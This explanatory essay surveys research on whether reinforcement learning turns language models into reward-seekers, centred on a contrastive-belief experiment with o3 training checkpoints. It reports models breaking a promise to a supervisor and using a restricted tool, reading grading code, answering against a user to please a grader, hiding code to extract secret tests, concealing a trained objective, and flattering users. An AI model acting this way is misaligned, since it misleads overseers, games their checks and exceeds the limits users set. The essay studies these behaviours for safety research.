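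Alex Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) explains how this can happen. Reward arrives after an action and strengthens the computations that produced that action. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of a robot with a rule to grab anything near the centre of its view that looks like trash. Rewarding the robot for collecting trash strengthens this rule, which does not involve reward. The robot would learn to pursue reward only if it sometimes acted on thoughts about reward and earned more as a result. If it never presses its own reward button, training never strengthens button-pressing. A robot that already cared about trash and understood its own training would have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would make the robot care about buttons instead.

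Unlike the robot, a language model has learned about reinforcement learning, graders and benchmarks from text before anyone trains it on rewards, so it doesn't have to discover the idea of reward by chance. If it sometimes considers what a grader is likely to check, and its score rises when it does, the mechanism Turner describes will strengthen that kind of thinking. Reward can therefore produce a model that pursues reward, but it doesn't have to. The outcome depends on what the model already tends to think about and which thoughts raise its reward.

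Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward on the current episode, and argues that some similar motivations are at least about as plausible. For instance, a chatbot might aim to be the version that a company keeps after an A/B test. Such a chatbot would behave like a reward-seeker in training but might also care about what happens after the conversation ends.

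### How the experiment worked

During training, an automatic grader scores a model's answers. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that pursues high scores behaves identically to one that shares the developers' aims. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety testing organisation Apollo Research, distinguished the two kinds of model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

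The researchers trained the models further on invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, that treated the belief about the grader as established fact. They did not state the belief in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise a test. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The documents described what someone preferred or rewarded and never how AI models behaved, since a model might simply have imitated the behaviour.

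The beliefs were about three choices of programming style with no right answer: building a list with a compact expression or a loop, using single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program stop. The documents attributed these preferences to the grader, to users, to OpenAI's leadership, or, as a control, to a fictional European law. Each set contained about 4,600 documents.

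Teaching a model about one party at a time did not work. A model that had learned that European law required compact expressions reasoned that OpenAI's leadership must support the law, and adopted the style to please the leadership. Højmark and colleagues therefore always gave two parties opposite preferences. They trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader wanted compact expressions and users wanted loops, and another copy to believe the reverse. The result is the difference between the copies, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define it:

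grader gap = rate of compact expressions when the grader wants them − rate when the other party wants them.

If the first copy used compact expressions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero, whatever style it normally used.

### What o3 did

The researchers applied the method to several versions of o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so none of these versions was the o3 that customers used. Across 14 coding evaluations, the versions often followed the grader over users or the leadership, and the average gap grew from the early versions to the late ones. Gaps between the other parties stayed comparatively flat, so training had not just made the model more responsive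 to anyone's preferences.

Another test was about honesty instead of programming style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

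| Belief about the grader | Early version | Late version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the odds that the model would break its promise by about 2 in the early version and by 68 in the late one. The late version often explained why in its written reasoning. A second honesty test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

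The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion changed little. The large effect came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed this would score well, but that is weak evidence of how it would act with no grader.

These results are hard to explain by a fixed habit such as "finish the task by any means", because such a habit would not change with the model's beliefs about the grader. But a more abstract habit fits them well. If training had repeatedly strengthened the step "work out what is being graded, then do that", the model would behave this way without valuing reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues wrote their definition to cover both a model that treats approval as its final goal and one that seeks approval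 for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself.

The experiment also leaves open whether o3 would go as far as Dewey's agent and seize the signal. Two groups that test AI models have found some behaviour in that direction, though it stops short of seizing the signal. On Højmark and colleagues' reward-seeking evaluations, the o3 versions searched for or read the grading code in up to a third of samples. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 because a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about secret tests.

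### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please users, the grader and the leadership respectively. On a set of short programming tasks, each copy consistently sided with the party it had learned to please. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

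The evidence has several limits. All the o3 versions came from one training run, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The results apply to coding and similar agent tasks, where reinforcement learning is intensive and graders are easy to notice. On some tasks the models rarely recalled the beliefs they had learned. The documents may have had side effects. In the early version, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because both made honesty more prominent. Although the researchers balanced the two parties' documents for length, number and tone, they can't rule out some other difference that made one party more persuasive.

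*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), by a student on a safety research course, applied the method to another model, Olmo 3, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Its training may have been too small or too uniform to produce the effect, but the two models differ in too many ways to identify the cause from this comparison. The result does show that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't always make a model a reward-seeker by this measure.

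Evidence from Anthropic's models suggests the opposite, though it comes from a different kind of test. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic altered Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. However, a model could be aware of a grader, or even reason about oversight outside the story of a task, which OpenAI calls "metagaming", without pursuing the grader's approval.

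### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

If training only sometimes produces reward-seekers, it would help to predict when. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait is something a model does at a measurable rate, such as breaking promises or reasoning about graders. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that engineers can act on those pressures instead of only punishing the trait.

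The most basic pressure is selection by reward. If s is the share of answers with a trait, then after a small training step

change in s ≈ step size × s(1 − s) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

This is the replicator equation from population genetics, and Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy reduces to it when training is weak. The outcome depends on how common the trait is at the start and how much extra reward it brings. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies an equation of this type to another model. It fits the equation's one learning constant to a single run, then compares the predictions with the reward gains in 318 training runs. It also uses the predictions to design filters and reward changes against faults such as unnecessary formatting.

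Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that more varied training, for a fixed amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. To see why, suppose a model can handle each kind of task in three ways. It can use its default approach, which earns nothing; a habit specific to that task, which starts out a hundredth as common as the default; or reasoning about what the grader will reward, which starts out a millionth as common as the default. The last two always earn full reward. Each batch of training doubles the weight of a strategy that earns reward, and the company has enough computing power for 24 batches.

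Grader-reasoning is the same on every task, so all 24 batches strengthen it, while a habit gets stronger only in batches of its own task. With three kinds of task, each habit's weight doubles eight times and ends at 2.56 times the default's. The weight of grader-reasoning doubles 24 times and ends at 16.8 times the default's.

| Kinds of task | Default | Task-specific habit | Grader-reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
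| 1 | under 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 2% | 70% | 29% |
| 3 | 5% | 13% | 82% |
| 6 | 6% | 1% | 94% |

In every row, the training rewards both strategies equally, and only the variety of tasks changes. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result. Reward-seeking can become dominant even when it starts out rarer, if the training tasks are varied enough. The boundary between where it does and doesn't become dominant is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot of its initial frequency against task variety.

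In real training, a strategy that occurs once in a million attempts may never appear in the answers the company scores, in which case no reward can strengthen it. Reasoning about the grader may also transfer poorly from, say, coding to poetry. More importantly, working out what the user meant by a request also works across tasks, so varied training should favour that too.

Reward distinguishes these two general strategies only on tasks where the grader makes mistakes. Suppose faulty tests reward the wrong answer on 5% of tasks, so grader-reasoning always earns the reward and working out the user's intention earns it 95% of the time. Over 24 batches, the second strategy then doubles 1.2 fewer times. If the two began equally common, grader-reasoning would end up 2.3 times as common as the other. With perfect tests they would stay equally common, so making graders accurate matters more here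 than making training less varied.

### When the grader is the user

In the o3 experiment, the user and the grader wanted opposite things. When a company trains a model on user feedback, the user is also the grader. A test for whether the model seeks the user's approval would therefore need cases where what the user rates highly differs from what they want on reflection. For example, one copy of a chatbot could learn from documents that people give thumbs-ups to praise but later say they would rather have had criticism, while another copy learns that they give thumbs-ups to criticism but would rather have had praise. If each copy gave users what it had learned they rate highly, it would be pursuing approval.

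In ordinary use, a model that pursues approval and a model with agreeable habits both praise the business plan. The table shows cases where these two models and a model that aims to help should all behave differently.

| Situation | Pursues approval | Has agreeable habits | Aims to help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User gives thumbs-ups only to harsh reviews | Harsh, even if the plan is good | Still praises the plan | Frank about faults, says if it is good |
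| Model knows that nobody will rate the answer | No reason to flatter | Still praises the plan | Frank about faults |
| Model finds a new way to hide a failure | Hides it if the user won't find out | Hides it only if this resembles something training rewarded | Reports it |

Much of the existing evidence is consistent with models acting from habit. Yang and colleagues found most of the sycophancy in their models after the imitation stage, before any training on preferences, so reward can't have created it. Meta's chatbot repeatedly said "Bye!" to a user who was typing gibberish, which was unlikely to earn a heart from him. However, its training scores came from the heart predictor P[Love], which favoured goodbyes. The behaviour is therefore evidence against the chatbot pursuing users' hearts, but not against it pursuing a high score from P[Love].

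Williams and colleagues' simulations are harder to interpret. Their assistant learned to give harmful answers to users whose favourite colour was red. This looks like a triggered habit, because red has no connection with approval outside that training. But a model trained only on conversations about risky acts also began to lie about bookings. It may have learned a general tendency to please users, or the new training may have weakened its earlier safety training as a whole. Changing the model's beliefs about what users reward, without changing the users, could help distinguish these explanations.

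Højmark and colleagues suggest that one model could rely on rules of thumb about satisfying users in ordinary chat and reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training. A model can also hide what it is pursuing. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models and conceal that aim, so that researchers could practise finding it. This shows that such an objective is possible, but not that user feedback would produce one.

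The difference matters when a company tries to remove flattery. If the flattery is a habit, a penalty for undeserved agreement should weaken it, at least in conversations like those in training. If the model is pursuing approval, the penalty may only teach it what the company now checks, and it would still have a reason to flatter users wherever the check is weak. Its score on a sycophancy test would improve in both cases. To look for the difference, the company could train one copy of the corrected model to believe that the grader still penalises flattery and another to believe that it no longer does. If only the first copy stays frank, the model is still pursuing approval.
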